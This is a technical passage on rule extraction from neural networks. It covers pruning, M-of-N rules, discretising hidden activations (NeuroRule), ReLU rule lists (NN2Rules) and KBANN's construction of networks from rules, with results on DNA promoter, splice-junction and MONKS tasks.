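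#### Signs of over-pruning

The most obvious sign of pruning too far is a sudden drop in accuracy or fidelity that retraining doesn't repair. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, deleting any one of the six connections gives the wrong answer on at least one of the four inputs. For example, without the connection from h1 to the output, the output is always false. A unit that is always on or always off after pruning, or a class that no rule predicts, is also a sign that the program has removed something important.

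Other failures are easier to miss. Deleting the connection from h2 to the output turns exclusive-or into ordinary "or", which gives the wrong answer only when both inputs are true. If both inputs are true in 2% of the examples, the pruned network is still 98% accurate. Checking fidelity separately for each class and for rare combinations of inputs makes such errors easier to notice.

### Splitting units that keep too many inputs

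Some hidden units still have many inputs after pruning. In 1997, Rudy Setiono proposed splitting them. His method first reduces the unit's activations to a few distinct values. It then trains a small new network, with its own hidden layer, to predict from the inputs which value the unit will have, and prunes that network. If one of the new hidden units still has too many inputs, the method splits that unit in the same way.

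Splitting can shorten the rules because the new units provide intermediate concepts. For example, the inputs to the unit that needs ten of 20 can be divided into two halves of ten, each with new units for "at least 1", "at least 2", and so on up to "at least 10". Each half's ten units need 1,023 conjunctive rules in total. Another 11 rules, such as "at least 4 of the first half and at least 6 of the second", combine the halves. That makes 2,057 rules instead of 184,756. Dividing each half into two groups of five in the same way reduces the total to 205.

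This arrangement was worked out by hand, and training may not produce anything as neat. Splitting a unit also replaces it with a new network that only imitates it, so a rule about the intermediate units doesn't necessarily correspond to any step in the original computation.

Another option is to leave the connections in place and fit a short description to the unit's behaviour. Al Iqbal (2011) does this in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* by running the training examples through the network, recording the inputs and output of every unit, and growing a decision tree for each unit. A tree tests only the inputs that help it predict the unit's output, so it can ignore weak connections. The running time grows with the square of the number of inputs, not exponentially.

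A tree grown from examples is smaller because it only approximates the unit. An exact tree for the unit that needs ten of 20 inputs would have at least 184,756 routes to "on", whereas a tree grown from 1,000 examples can have at most 1,000 routes in total. The smaller tree may be accurate on inputs like those in the examples but wrong on others.

### Whether the connections have to be sparse

Whether a densely connected unit needs a long description depends on what kinds of rules are allowed. A single M-of-N rule is enough for the unit that switches on when at least ten of its 20 inputs are on. The weights don't have to be equal. Liu and colleagues give a test for units that switch on when their weighted sum reaches the threshold. Once all the weights have been made positive, such a unit is equivalent to "k of n" if the k smallest weights together reach the threshold and the k − 1 largest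 do not.

In one example, a unit has weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.8. Any two weights add up to at least 0.8, but no single weight is more than 0.5, so the rule is "2 of 5". An earlier algorithm by Tsukimoto, which writes only conjunctive rules, produces ten rules for the same unit.

A single irrelevant connection can make this test fail. Liu and colleagues also consider a unit with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1, and a threshold of 29. The last input never affects the result, and the unit is equivalent to "3 of the first 6". But no "k of 7" rule fits, so their basic algorithm breaks the unit into cases and returns an expression in which the six relevant inputs appear 34 times. Deleting the irrelevant connection first would let the algorithm find the short rule without changing the unit's behaviour. They suggest a version of the algorithm that also tries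 setting aside the smallest weight, though it may take much longer.

Units with very unequal weights can have short descriptions too. Liu and colleagues look for units where, at every step, the input with the largest remaining weight is either sufficient by itself or indispensable. With weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a threshold of 1, the first input is indispensable because the others add up to only 0.8. The other inputs must then supply 0.5, and the second is also indispensable because the last four add up to only 0.4. Any one of those four can supply the remaining 0.1, so the rule is "x1 and x2 and (x3 or x4 or x5 or x6)".

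In an extreme case, a unit could have 20 inputs whose weights are successive powers of two, from 1 to 524,288. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so this procedure works for any whole-number threshold. The unit never needs more than 20 conjunctive rules, even though no two weights are equal.

The difficult units lie between these extremes, with many weights that are neither equal nor dominated by a few large ones. Grouping similar weights helps because only the number of true inputs in each group matters. If the groups have sizes n₁, n₂, …, the number of cases to consider is

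(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × …

If 20 inputs are grouped by equal weight, one group gives 21 cases, two groups of ten give 121, four groups of five give 1,296, and 20 separate weights give 1,048,576. M-of-N rules can therefore handle a dense unit with a few distinct weights, but one with many distinct weights usually needs pruning, approximation or numerical weights in its rules. Towell and Shavlik thought that individual conjunctive rules were often clearer than individual M-of-N rules, but that the full set of M-of-N rules was usually clearer because it was much smaller.

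Most of the functions a dense unit could compute have none of these simple forms. According to bounds that Liu and colleagues cite, step units with 20 inputs can compute more than 10⁵⁷ functions. Fewer than 10³³ of them have the nested form in which each input in turn is sufficient or indispensable, and there are only about 46 billion possible M-of-N rules. Training doesn't produce functions at random, so we can't infer from these counts how often trained units have short rules.

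Towell and Shavlik found that the weights in their knowledge-based networks tended to form loose clusters, which favours short rules. But those networks started with weights taken from rules, so the finding may not apply to networks that start with random weights. Even in the promoter network, five of the nine extracted rules contained two to four different numerical weights.

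## Making hidden activations binary

The rules so far rely on every input to a unit being exactly 0 or 1. Each connection then contributes either its full weight or nothing, and the sum depends only on which inputs are on, so a program can find the rules by adding weights, without running the network. As Al Iqbal noted, the subset and M-of-N methods therefore need hidden units with a step function or a close approximation to one.

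Rules for the first hidden layer usually introduce no errors. In Towell and Shavlik's DNA problems, the input units are always 0 or 1, so an exact rule for a unit in that layer correctly identifies when its activation exceeds 0.5. Errors can begin in the next layer, whose inputs are hidden activations. Towell and Shavlik could stop training once every output was within 0.2 of its target, but hidden units have no targets, so ordinary training doesn't directly push their activations towards 0 or 1.

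### When "true" means 0.8

The unit Z from the M-of-N example has weights of 6.1 from A, C and F, a threshold of 10.9, and the rule "2 of {A, C, F}". Suppose A, C and F are hidden units, with A and C at 0.8 and F at 0. If activations above 0.5 count as true, A and C are both true and the rule fires. But their weighted sum is only 2 × 6.1 × 0.8 = 9.76, so Z stays off. The rule can also fail to fire when Z switches on. With A at 1 and both C and F at 0.45, only A counts as true, but the sum is 11.59, which is above the threshold.

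If A, C and F were always at either 0 or 0.8, each connection would contribute either 0 or 4.88, and the correct rule would be "A and C and F". A unit's values don't have to be 0 and 1, as long as it has only two. The problem arises when the same unit is sometimes at 0.8 and sometimes at 1. A and C switch Z on when both are at 1 but not when both are at 0.8, and a rule that treats both values as true can't express the difference.

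How close to binary the activations must be depends on the unit. If every activation is within δ of 0 or 1, the unit's weighted sum differs from its binary value by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The rule still matches the unit if this difference is less than the gap between the threshold and the nearest sum that binary inputs can produce. For Z, the gap is 1.3 and the absolute weights add up to 18.3, so a δ of 0.07 is small enough. For a unit with 20 inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 9.5, the gap is 0.5, so δ must be below 0.025. A logistic unit's activation is only that close to 0 or 1 when its sum is more than about 3.7 from its threshold. Densely connected units therefore tend to need inputs that are closer to binary, and they also tend to have more rules.

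### Why one cut can be too few

A cut is a value that divides a unit's activations into "low" and "high". Moving the cut away from 0.5 can fix some errors, but sometimes no single cut works. Suppose an output unit fires when h1 + h2 exceeds 1, and the hidden units take these values:

| h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | on |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | off |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | on |
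| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | off |

The first two rows have the same h2, so the rules can tell them apart only with a cut on h1 between 0.3 and 0.6. The last two rows also have the same h2, so telling them apart requires a cut on h1 between 0.6 and 0.9. No single cut can lie in both ranges, so h1 needs two cuts.

With cuts on h1 at 0.45 and 0.75 and one on h2 at 0.45, two rules are enough for the four points: "if h1 exceeds 0.75, then on" and "if h1 and h2 both exceed 0.45, then on". They still fail at other points. At (0.8, 0.1), for example, the first rule fires but the sum is only 0.9.

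The boundary h1 + h2 = 1 is a diagonal line, and rules that cut each unit's range into levels can only approximate it with a staircase. If all pairs of activations between 0 and 1 are equally common and the k levels are equally wide, the best staircase misclassifies 1/(2k) of the pairs, which is 25% with two levels, 12.5% with four and 5% with ten.

Some networks need graded activations. Thrun trained a network with five hidden units to calculate the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's joint angles. If those hidden units could only be 0 or 1, they would have 32 combinations, so the network could output at most 32 positions.

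### Steepening the activation function

Towell and Shavlik's reply was that a small change to the logistic function makes units behave almost like steps. The change is to multiply the distance from the threshold by a slope k:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − t)))

An ordinary logistic unit has steepness k = 1, and Towell and Shavlik used 5 or more. If a is the unit's original activation, steepening raises the ratio a/(1 − a) to the power k. An activation of 0.8 has a ratio of 4, and 4⁵ is 1,024, so with k = 5 the activation becomes 0.999. An activation of 0.525 only rises to 0.62. Any activation that started between about 0.39 and 0.61 is still between 0.1 and 0.9 afterwards.

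Those figures assume that the unit's own inputs stay the same, which is true only in the first hidden layer. For example, when A and C rise from 0.8 to 0.999, the sum at Z rises from 9.76 to 12.19 and Z switches on. The rule "2 of {A, C, F}" now describes Z correctly, but Z no longer does what it did in the original network. The M-of-N method retrains the thresholds to deal with such changes. A higher threshold could switch Z off again, but it would also switch Z off when A and C had been at 1 from the start.

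Steepening can also appear to work when it hasn't. In the four-point example, a slope of 5 moves 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to about 0.01, 0.88 and 1.00. The output is still correct for all four points, but only because 0.88 and 1.00 remain different. With a true step at 0.5, (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3) both become (1, 0), and no threshold on the output can separate them. Placing the step on h1 between 0.6 and 0.9 would merge 0.6 with 0.3 instead, which fails on the other pair.

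Calling the assumption "not particularly restrictive" therefore seems fair for the networks Towell and Shavlik built, but not for trained networks in general. In 1991, they reported that inspecting their trained networks supported the assumption. Their later results are consistent with this. On the promoter task, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples. But these were knowledge-based networks, which had started out as rules, and Towell and Shavlik acknowledged in the 1991 paper that randomly configured networks violate the method's assumptions.

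### Using more than two levels

If two values per unit are too few, a program can use three or four. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, worked through an example of this kind of discretisation from start to finish. Their task was to sort fictional people into Group A and Group B using nine attributes, including salary, commission, age and the value of their house. Group A consists of people who are:

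- under 40 and earn 50,000 to 100,000
- 40 to 59 and earn 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over and earn 25,000 to 75,000

The network learned this from 1,000 examples, generated with a random perturbation of 5%. Lu and colleagues converted the attributes into 86 binary inputs. One input is on if the salary is at least 25,000, another if it is at least 50,000, and so on. The inputs for age work the same way, in steps of ten years. The network began with four hidden units, whose activations ranged from −1 to 1, and more than 350 connections. They pruned it for as long as accuracy stayed above 90%, which left seven inputs, three hidden units and 17 connections. The pruned network classified 96.3% of the training examples correctly.

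#### From activations to levels

The program then grouped each hidden unit's activations into clusters:

1. Use the activation for the first training example as the centre of the first cluster.
2. For each of the other examples, find the nearest centre. If it is within a distance ε, add the activation to that cluster. Otherwise, start a new cluster.
3. Replace every activation with the average of its cluster.
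4. Check the network's accuracy with these averages in place of the real activations.
5. If the accuracy is too low, reduce ε and start again.

With ε = 0.6, the network kept its accuracy and the hidden units had two or three levels each.

| Hidden unit | Inputs left after pruning | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | salary at least 125,000; any commission; age at least 40; age at least 60 | −1, 0, 1 |
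| h2 | salary at least 100,000; age at least 40 | 0, 1 |
| h3 | salary at least 25,000; salary at least 50,000; any commission; age at least 40; age at least 60 | −1, 0.24, 1 |

This makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. The next table gives the activation of the Group A output for each.

| h1 | h2 | h3 = −1 | h3 = 0.24 | h3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
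| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Three rules cover the five combinations with a high output:

- if h2 = 0 and h3 = −1, then Group A
- if h1 = −1 and h2 = 1 and h3 = −1, then Group A
- if h1 = −1 and h2 = 0 and h3 = 0.24, then Group A

Everyone else belongs to Group B. If all 18 combinations can occur, h3 needs two cuts, as h1 did in the four-point example, because the group changes between 0.24 and 1 in the first row and between −1 and 0.24 in the second. But h1 doesn't need its third level here, because 0 and 1 never lead to different groups. Merging them would reduce the table to 12 combinations.

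#### From levels to inputs

The program next finds which inputs produce each level. For instance, h2 is at 1 if the person earns at least 100,000 or is at least 40, and at 0 otherwise. Substituting such rules into the three above, and dropping a combination that would require someone to be both under 40 and over 60, leaves four rules for Group A:

- if salary is below 100,000, there is no commission and age is under 40
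- if salary is at least 25,000, there is some commission and age is at least 60
- if salary is below 125,000, there is no commission and age is 40 to 59
- if salary is 50,000 to 100,000, there is some commission and age is under 40

People in this dataset receive a commission only if they earn less than 75,000, so the four rules are equivalent to the original definition of Group A.

On 1,000 test examples, the pruned network was 100% accurate, compared with 96.0% for C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. C4.5's rule extractor produced 18 rules. The network's 100% accuracy was one of the best results. Across the eight problems that Lu and colleagues reported, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three, equally accurate on one and less accurate on four. On one of the harder problems, two of the five extracted rules matched parts of the true definition exactly. The least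 accurate of the five assigned 503 of the 10,000 test examples to Group A, and only 78.3% of those assignments were correct.

The task also suited the method unusually well. The true boundaries were multiples of 25,000 for salary and of 20 years for age, so they fell on steps in the input coding. In real data, boundaries may fall between steps, and then no rule built from those inputs could match them exactly.

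### What each extra level costs

The number of combinations is the units' numbers of levels multiplied together, so adding a level to one unit enlarges the table. A fourth level for h1 would increase it from 18 rows to 24, and a third level for h2 would increase it to 27. With 20 hidden units, two levels per unit give about a million combinations, and three give about 3.5 billion.

Every level also needs its own rules, and those for a middle level are more complicated because the sum has to lie between two limits. For a unit with ten equally weighted binary inputs, the rule might be "at least 4 but fewer than 7 of the 10 are on". A middle level may also be harder to understand, because people can often name something that is true or false, but it is less clear what "h3 is at 0.24" means.

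Using fewer levels makes the rules simpler but less faithful to the network. With ε = 0.6, a cluster can extend 0.6 on either side of its first member, covering more than half of the range from −1 to 1. The program replaces all the activations in that cluster with one number. Halving ε narrows the clusters but raises the maximum number of levels per unit from four to seven, and the largest possible table for three hidden units from 64 rows to 343.

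The errors can also build up from one layer to the next. Thrun warned about this for approximate methods in deep networks, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. More encouragingly, González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, trained deep networks on known logical functions and found that discretising the activations did not significantly reduce accuracy. However, logical functions have only true-or-false inputs and outputs, so graded activations matter less than they would for predicting, say, a position.

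A program can also choose cuts by their effect on the next layer. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) describes a method that starts with a statement about one unit, such as "h2n0 is at most −0.37244028". It then uses C5.0, a program that learns rules from examples, to predict from the previous layer's activations whether that statement is true. This avoids cuts that make no difference to the next layer, such as the one between levels 0 and 1 of h1 in NeuroRule. But each new cut becomes another statement to explain, and such a precise threshold doesn't make it easier to say what the unit represents.

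### Units with no upper limit

Many modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU's activation is 0 if its sum is below the threshold, and otherwise equals the amount by which the sum exceeds it:

a = max(0, s − t)

Zero is a natural value for "off" in a ReLU, but "on" could be any positive value, such as 0.1 or 50. If A, C and F were ReLUs, A alone could switch Z on with an activation of 2, which contributes 12.2. A and C together would not switch Z on with activations of 0.5 each, which contribute 6.1 in total. The rule "2 of {A, C, F}" would be wrong in both cases.

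The test for a sufficient set of conditions also stops working, because it relies on the worst setting of the inputs that a rule doesn't mention, and an input with a negative weight can now subtract far more than that weight. A program would need an upper bound on each activation, and that bound might be too loose to be useful. Steepening doesn't help either, because multiplying s − t by five just makes a ReLU's activation five times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by five would undo the change.

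#### Rules with formulas attached

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) handles ReLUs without requiring each unit to be true or false. It describes each unit by a list of rules, each with a formula for the unit's activation. For inputs that satisfy a given rule, the activation is either 0 or a weighted sum of the network's inputs.

They illustrated this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is either red or yellow, and either small, medium or big. The two hidden units are

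- n1 = max(0, 4 red + yellow + small + 2 medium + 2 big − 5)
- n2 = max(0, 3 red + 2 yellow + 2 small + 3 medium + 3 big − 5)

where each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The output is "ripe" if n1 + n2 is at least 1.

If the tomato is red, n1 and n2 both simplify to medium + big. Their sum is 2 × (medium + big), which reaches 1 if the tomato is medium or big but not if it is small. If the tomato is yellow, both hidden units are 0. The network's rules are therefore "if red and medium, then ripe" and "if red and big, then ripe".

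In a larger network, the method repeats this for every unit. It takes one rule from each incoming unit, checks that the rules can all hold at once, adds up their formulas, weighted by the connection weights, and works out where the result is positive. With p incoming units and n rules for each, there are nᵖ combinations, so six units with ten rules each give a million.

Lal and Mithal avoid checking all of them by making every rule mention the attributes in the same order. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, so a program can sort the lists and merge them quickly. The merged list has at most p × n rules, or 60 in this case. The drawback is that a fixed order fragments some rules. If colour has to come before size, "if medium" becomes "if red and medium" and "if yellow and medium".

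Lal and Mithal tested the method on four datasets, using networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The full rule lists had 100% fidelity by design. Lal and Mithal also tried keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | All rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
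| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

It thus took 12,802 rules to describe when a network with nine hidden units predicts a high income. The training data contained only 1,793 different cases that called for such a rule, so memorising them would have taken far fewer rules. The shorter lists are much easier to handle and still match the network closely overall, but on the nursery and car data they match only about half of its mistakes. Towell and Shavlik's splice-junction rules were even worse at matching their network's mistakes.

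NN2Rules also loses part of the benefit of unit-by-unit compilation, because its rules don't let a reader follow a decision through the hidden units, as the rules for the exclusive-or network do. It analyses each unit separately but writes every rule in terms of the network's inputs. NN2Rules also requires categorical inputs, so Lal and Mithal had to divide numerical attributes such as age into three ranges before training.

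### Checking whether a network is suitable

The simplest check is to run a set of examples through the network and draw a histogram of each hidden unit's activations. Two narrow peaks mean the unit is close to binary, wherever the peaks are. A third peak suggests it may need another level, and a broad spread suggests a few levels may not be enough. For a ReLU, the bar at 0 shows how often the unit is off, and the spread of the other values shows whether it takes one value or many when it is on.

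Even when few activations are intermediate, many inputs can produce at least one. Suppose each unit is between its peaks on 5% of examples, independently of the others. With three hidden units, 14% of examples have at least one such activation, and with 20 hidden units, 64% do. Whether making these activations binary changes any answers depends on the weights, so it can't be determined from a histogram alone.

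A more direct test is to replace each hidden activation with its level, keep the weights and thresholds unchanged, and run the examples again. The test must use the exact levels rather than a steeper curve, because a curve can preserve small differences that the rules will lose. Replacing one unit's activations at a time helps locate a problem, but the test must also replace them all together, because changes that are harmless separately can add up.

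NeuroRule's version of this test measures accuracy, but fidelity is a better measure if the aim is to understand the network. Rounding the hidden activations in the soft exclusive-or network from the first section would pass an accuracy test, even though it changes two of the network's four answers.

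## Initialising the network from known rules

Towell and Shavlik's networks suited rule extraction largely because they began as rules. The program that built them was KBANN, short for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks. It converts an existing rule set, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, into a network and then trains the network on examples. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the conversion using an example with five rules:

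- if B and Z, then A
- if C and D, then B
- if E and F and G, then B
- if Y and not X, then Z
- if S and T, then Y

The output unit is A, the hidden units include B, Y and Z, and the other letters are inputs. The conversion has seven steps:

1. Rewrite alternatives. B has two rules, so the program gives each its own term: "if C and D, then B1" and "if E and F and G, then B2". A third rule, "if B1 or B2, then B", combines them.
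2. Make a unit for each term and a strong connection for each condition.
3. Number the units by level, which is the length of the longest path from an input. B1, B2 and Y are on level 1, B and Z on level 2, and A on level 3.
4. Add extra hidden units, if the user asks for them.
5. Add inputs that the rules don't mention but an expert considers relevant.
6. Connect every unit to every unit on the next level, with a weight of zero wherever the rules don't specify a connection.
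7. Add a small random number to every weight and threshold.

The first step is necessary because no single unit can represent both rules for B. Suppose C, D, E, F and G connected directly to B, with weights c, d, e, f and g, and B had a threshold of t. B should turn on when C and D are on, or when E, F and G are on, so c + d and e + f + g would each have to exceed t, and the five weights would add up to more than 2t. But B should stay off when only C, E and F are on, or only D and G, so c + e + f and d + g would each have to be at most t, and the five weights would add up to at most 2t.

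The weak connections from step 6 let training add conditions that the rules lack. Backpropagation adjusts connections but doesn't create them, so if the rule for Y should also have required C, the network can learn this only if C is already connected to Y. The random numbers in the last step matter most for the extra hidden units, because two units with the same connections and weights would receive identical adjustments and never learn different things.

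### Starting weights and thresholds

KBANN sets the weight of every strong connection to ω for an ordinary condition and −ω for a negated one.

Consider an "and" unit with P ordinary conditions and any number of negated ones. If all the conditions hold, the ordinary ones contribute Pω and the negated ones contribute nothing. If one condition fails, the sum drops by ω, either because an ordinary input is missing or because a negated input now subtracts ω. The highest sum that should leave the unit off is therefore (P − 1)ω. KBANN places the threshold halfway between the two:

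t = (P − ½)ω

An "or" unit should be on if at least one condition holds. Its sum is 0 if none does and at least ω otherwise, so the halfway point is

t = ω/2

Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well, which gives the example these starting values:

| Unit | Type | Strong connections | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | and | C, D: 4 each | 6 |
| B2 | and | E, F, G: 4 each | 10 |
| B | or | B1, B2: 4 each | 2 |
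| Y | and | S, T: 4 each | 6 |
| Z | and | Y: 4; X: −4 | 2 |
| A | and | B, Z: 4 each | 6 |

The sum can be as little as 2 away from the threshold, which gives a logistic unit an activation of 0.88 if it should be on and 0.12 if it should be off. These values aren't very close to binary, and the small activations of units that should be off can add up. If an "or" unit has five inputs at 0.12, they contribute 5 × 4 × 0.12 = 2.4, which exceeds its threshold of 2 even though none of its conditions holds. With four such inputs, the sum is about 1.9 and the unit stays just below 0.5. A larger ω would make the network follow the rules more strictly, but it would also push the units towards the flat ends of the logistic curve, where training is slower.

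### How training revises the rules

The network starts out with confident answers, and some of them are wrong. This is a problem for ordinary backpropagation. If an output unit has activation a and its target is d, the usual squared error changes with the unit's sum at a rate of

(a − d) × a × (1 − a)

If a is 0.01 and d is 1, the size of this signal is 0.0098, so the network hardly changes even though its answer is almost completely wrong. Towell and Shavlik therefore used a different measure of error, cross-entropy, for which the signal is proportional to a − d alone. In this example, that makes the signal about 100 times larger.

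Raymond Mooney worked on revising rules directly during the same period. Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, explain how changes in weights correspond to changes in rules. Strengthening a weak connection adds a condition, and shrinking a strong connection almost to zero removes one. Changing a threshold can alter how many conditions must hold. For example, lowering B2's threshold from 10 to 6 turns "E and F and G" into "2 of {E, F, G}".

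Training rarely leaves the weights this tidy, which is why the network needs rule extraction afterwards. Towell and Shavlik also proposed a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values, which would help keep the network interpretable. If a weight has moved by x, the penalty is proportional to

x² / (1 + x²)

The penalty is small for small changes but levels off for large ones, so the network can still make a few major revisions. The 1994 experiments didn't use it.

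### What the starting rules contribute to extraction

Besides naming the hidden units, the starting rules limit the number of strong connections. In the promoter network, the rules specify only about 90 of the roughly 3,000 connections. Almost all the others are weak connections from the 228 inputs to the 12 first-level units.

The weights also start in clusters. In the promoter network, one cluster starts at 4 and the other close to 0. Training loosens these clusters but usually doesn't erase them.

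A sparse structure is much less useful without the weights, at least for accuracy. Towell and Shavlik copied their promoter networks and replaced the rule-derived weights and thresholds with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The copies trained more slowly than the originals, made more errors on new examples, and did no better than ordinary, fully connected networks.

### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the whole process on promoters and splice junctions in 1993. They chose these problems partly because few real-world problems came with both classified examples and an approximately correct rule set.

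The promoter data consists of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The original rules rejected all 106, so they classified half correctly but identified no promoters. For splice junctions, Towell and Shavlik randomly selected 1,000 of 3,190 examples, each 60 nucleotides long. About a quarter mark the start of a superfluous stretch of DNA, a quarter mark the end of one, and the rest mark neither. The original 21 rules classified 61% correctly, again mostly by rejecting sequences. They recognised 40% of the ends and 3% of the starts.

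For both problems, Towell and Shavlik ran tenfold cross-validation ten times. In each run, they divided the examples into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other nine.

#### Accuracy

On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate on new examples than the subset rules or the rules from three other learning systems, including EITHER, which revises rules without building a network. The M-of-N rules and the network did not differ significantly in accuracy.

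The results for splice junctions were less impressive. The M-of-N rules were much better than the subset rules, but C4.5, which used no starting rules, did about as well as either the M-of-N rules or the network. In Towell and Shavlik's 1994 experiments, KBANN's test error was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's when training examples were scarce. With the largest set of splice-junction examples, the ordinary network was about two points better. One explanation they gave was that the starting rules can keep the network from finding a very different solution.

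#### Fidelity and size

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples:

| Problem and method | Overall agreement | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Promoters, subset | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Splice junctions, subset | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |

One of the figures in the first row must be slightly wrong, because overall agreement can't be higher than both of the separate agreement figures. But the promoter rules clearly matched an even smaller share of the network's mistakes than the splice-junction rules did.

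The promoter problem has only two possible answers, so rules that disagree with a wrong answer must be right. An agreement of 0.10 means that the M-of-N rules corrected about 90% of the network's mistakes on the training examples. This figure is probably based on few examples, since the promoter networks made few errors in training.

The subset method produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 rules, with 1,072 conditions, for splice junctions. The M-of-N sets had fewer rules than the original rule sets and about as many conditions. However, Towell and Shavlik counted the M-of-N rules before simplifying them, which can split one rule into several.

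Individual M-of-N rules can take some work to understand. One of the original rules for the region called "minus10" required T, A and T at positions −12, −11 and −7. An extracted rule about the same positions has two parts:

- at least two of these hold: C at −12, A at −11, T at −7
- none of these holds: A or G at −12; C, G or T at −11; C or G at −7

The second part rules out everything at −11 except A. The whole rule accepts three combinations: TAT, CAT and CAA. Training has kept the original pattern and added two variants.

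### Why the rules sometimes beat the network

On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules made slightly fewer errors on new examples than the network did. Towell (1991), in *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, reported that this happened often and called it surprising, because the rules are a simplified version of the network.

Towell and Shavlik considered whether M-of-N rules did well because they suit DNA. A promoter works if enough chemical bonds form between the DNA and a protein, and it may not matter which ones. This could help explain why the rules beat systems that can't easily express M-of-N rules, but not why they beat the network, which can represent any M-of-N rule.

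They thought it more likely that extraction reduces overfitting. As further evidence, they found that the gap between accuracy on training examples and on new ones was significantly smaller for the rules than for the network, as we would expect if the network had memorised details that the rules left out. The subset rules also had a small gap, but only because they did badly on both sets of examples, so a small gap alone doesn't show that extraction has improved anything.

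### Starting from faulty rules

Nobody knew exactly what was wrong with the original rules for the DNA problems, so Towell and Shavlik turned to the MONKS problems, where they could start from the correct rules and introduce errors themselves. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, it belongs if exactly two of its six attributes have a particular value, such as a round head or a smile.

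They deleted conditions, added unnecessary ones, or replaced correct conditions with unnecessary ones. They also negated conditions in the first problem and changed the required number of matches in the second, for instance from "exactly two" to "exactly four" or "at least three". This gave five faulty versions of the first rule set and 15 of the second.

For each version, they enlarged the training set step by step, extracted rules at each step with both the M-of-N and subset methods, and repeated the whole test 25 times.

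The network could not learn even its training examples for seven of the 15 faulty versions of the second problem. Swapping one required condition for an unnecessary one caused this, as did starting from "exactly four" or "exactly five". The M-of-N method rarely extracted the right rules from these networks, so the finding that the method usually needed fewer examples than the network comes from the other 13 versions.

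When the network could learn the problem, extraction worked well. The M-of-N method recovered the original rules in four of the five versions of the first problem, and added some useless conditions in the fifth. It also found the correct rules whenever the network learned the second problem. The subset method was less reliable. In one version of the first problem it never found a correct set of rules, although the network needed only half the robots to learn the problem.

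Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a network with bad starting rules would discard them and learn like an ordinary fully connected network with random starting weights, which reliably learned the second problem from 47% of the robots. Instead, the failed networks got stuck in local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. A likely reason is that cross-entropy strengthens the training signal only at the output units, so hidden units that start near 0 or 1 still respond weakly.

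The promoter rules were more tolerant of errors. In 1994, Towell and Shavlik added one irrelevant condition for every two existing ones, and KBANN was still more accurate than an ordinary network. It lost this advantage when they negated about 30% of the conditions, and it could tolerate losing only about 10% of the rules. They concluded that it is better to include a doubtful condition than to leave it out, but that completely false information is worse than none.

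### When units change their meaning

Towell and Shavlik assumed that units keep their meanings, based on inspecting trained networks, but they gave no figures for how often or how far meanings had shifted. The promoter rules offer some support for the assumption because they still depend mostly on the nucleotides in the original rules, although they no longer require every one to match.

KBANN can also guarantee that some units keep their meanings. If a user marks a rule as a definition, training doesn't change the incoming weights or threshold of that rule's unit. Towell and Shavlik did this for several units in the splice-junction network. It only makes sense for rules known to be correct, however, since freezing every unit would prevent the network from learning.

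A unit's meaning is most likely to shift when the starting rules lack a concept needed for the task. Suppose the rules are "if P and Q, then H" and "if H, then Y", but R and S together should also lead to Y. The network has no unit for "R and S", and KBANN's connections run only from one level to the next, so R and S can affect Y only through H.

No single unit can represent "P and Q, or R and S", for the same reason that B needed two extra units. Training may settle on a compromise such as "2 of {P, Q, R, S}", which also fires when only P and R are true. The original rule for H was correct, but the new one is wrong and is still called H. Opitz and Shavlik confirm in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that when rules are missing, training can corrupt even correct rules.

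#### Adding units for missing concepts

The obvious remedy is to add hidden units. Opitz and Shavlik's TopGen program uses the rules, the network and the training data to decide where to add them. Their experiments suggest that the location matters.

The splice-junction rules lacked some necessary concepts, so Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added units to that network. To make the new units easier to interpret, they connected each one to only 20 consecutive nucleotides and a single output. The additions made both the network and the extracted rules more accurate.

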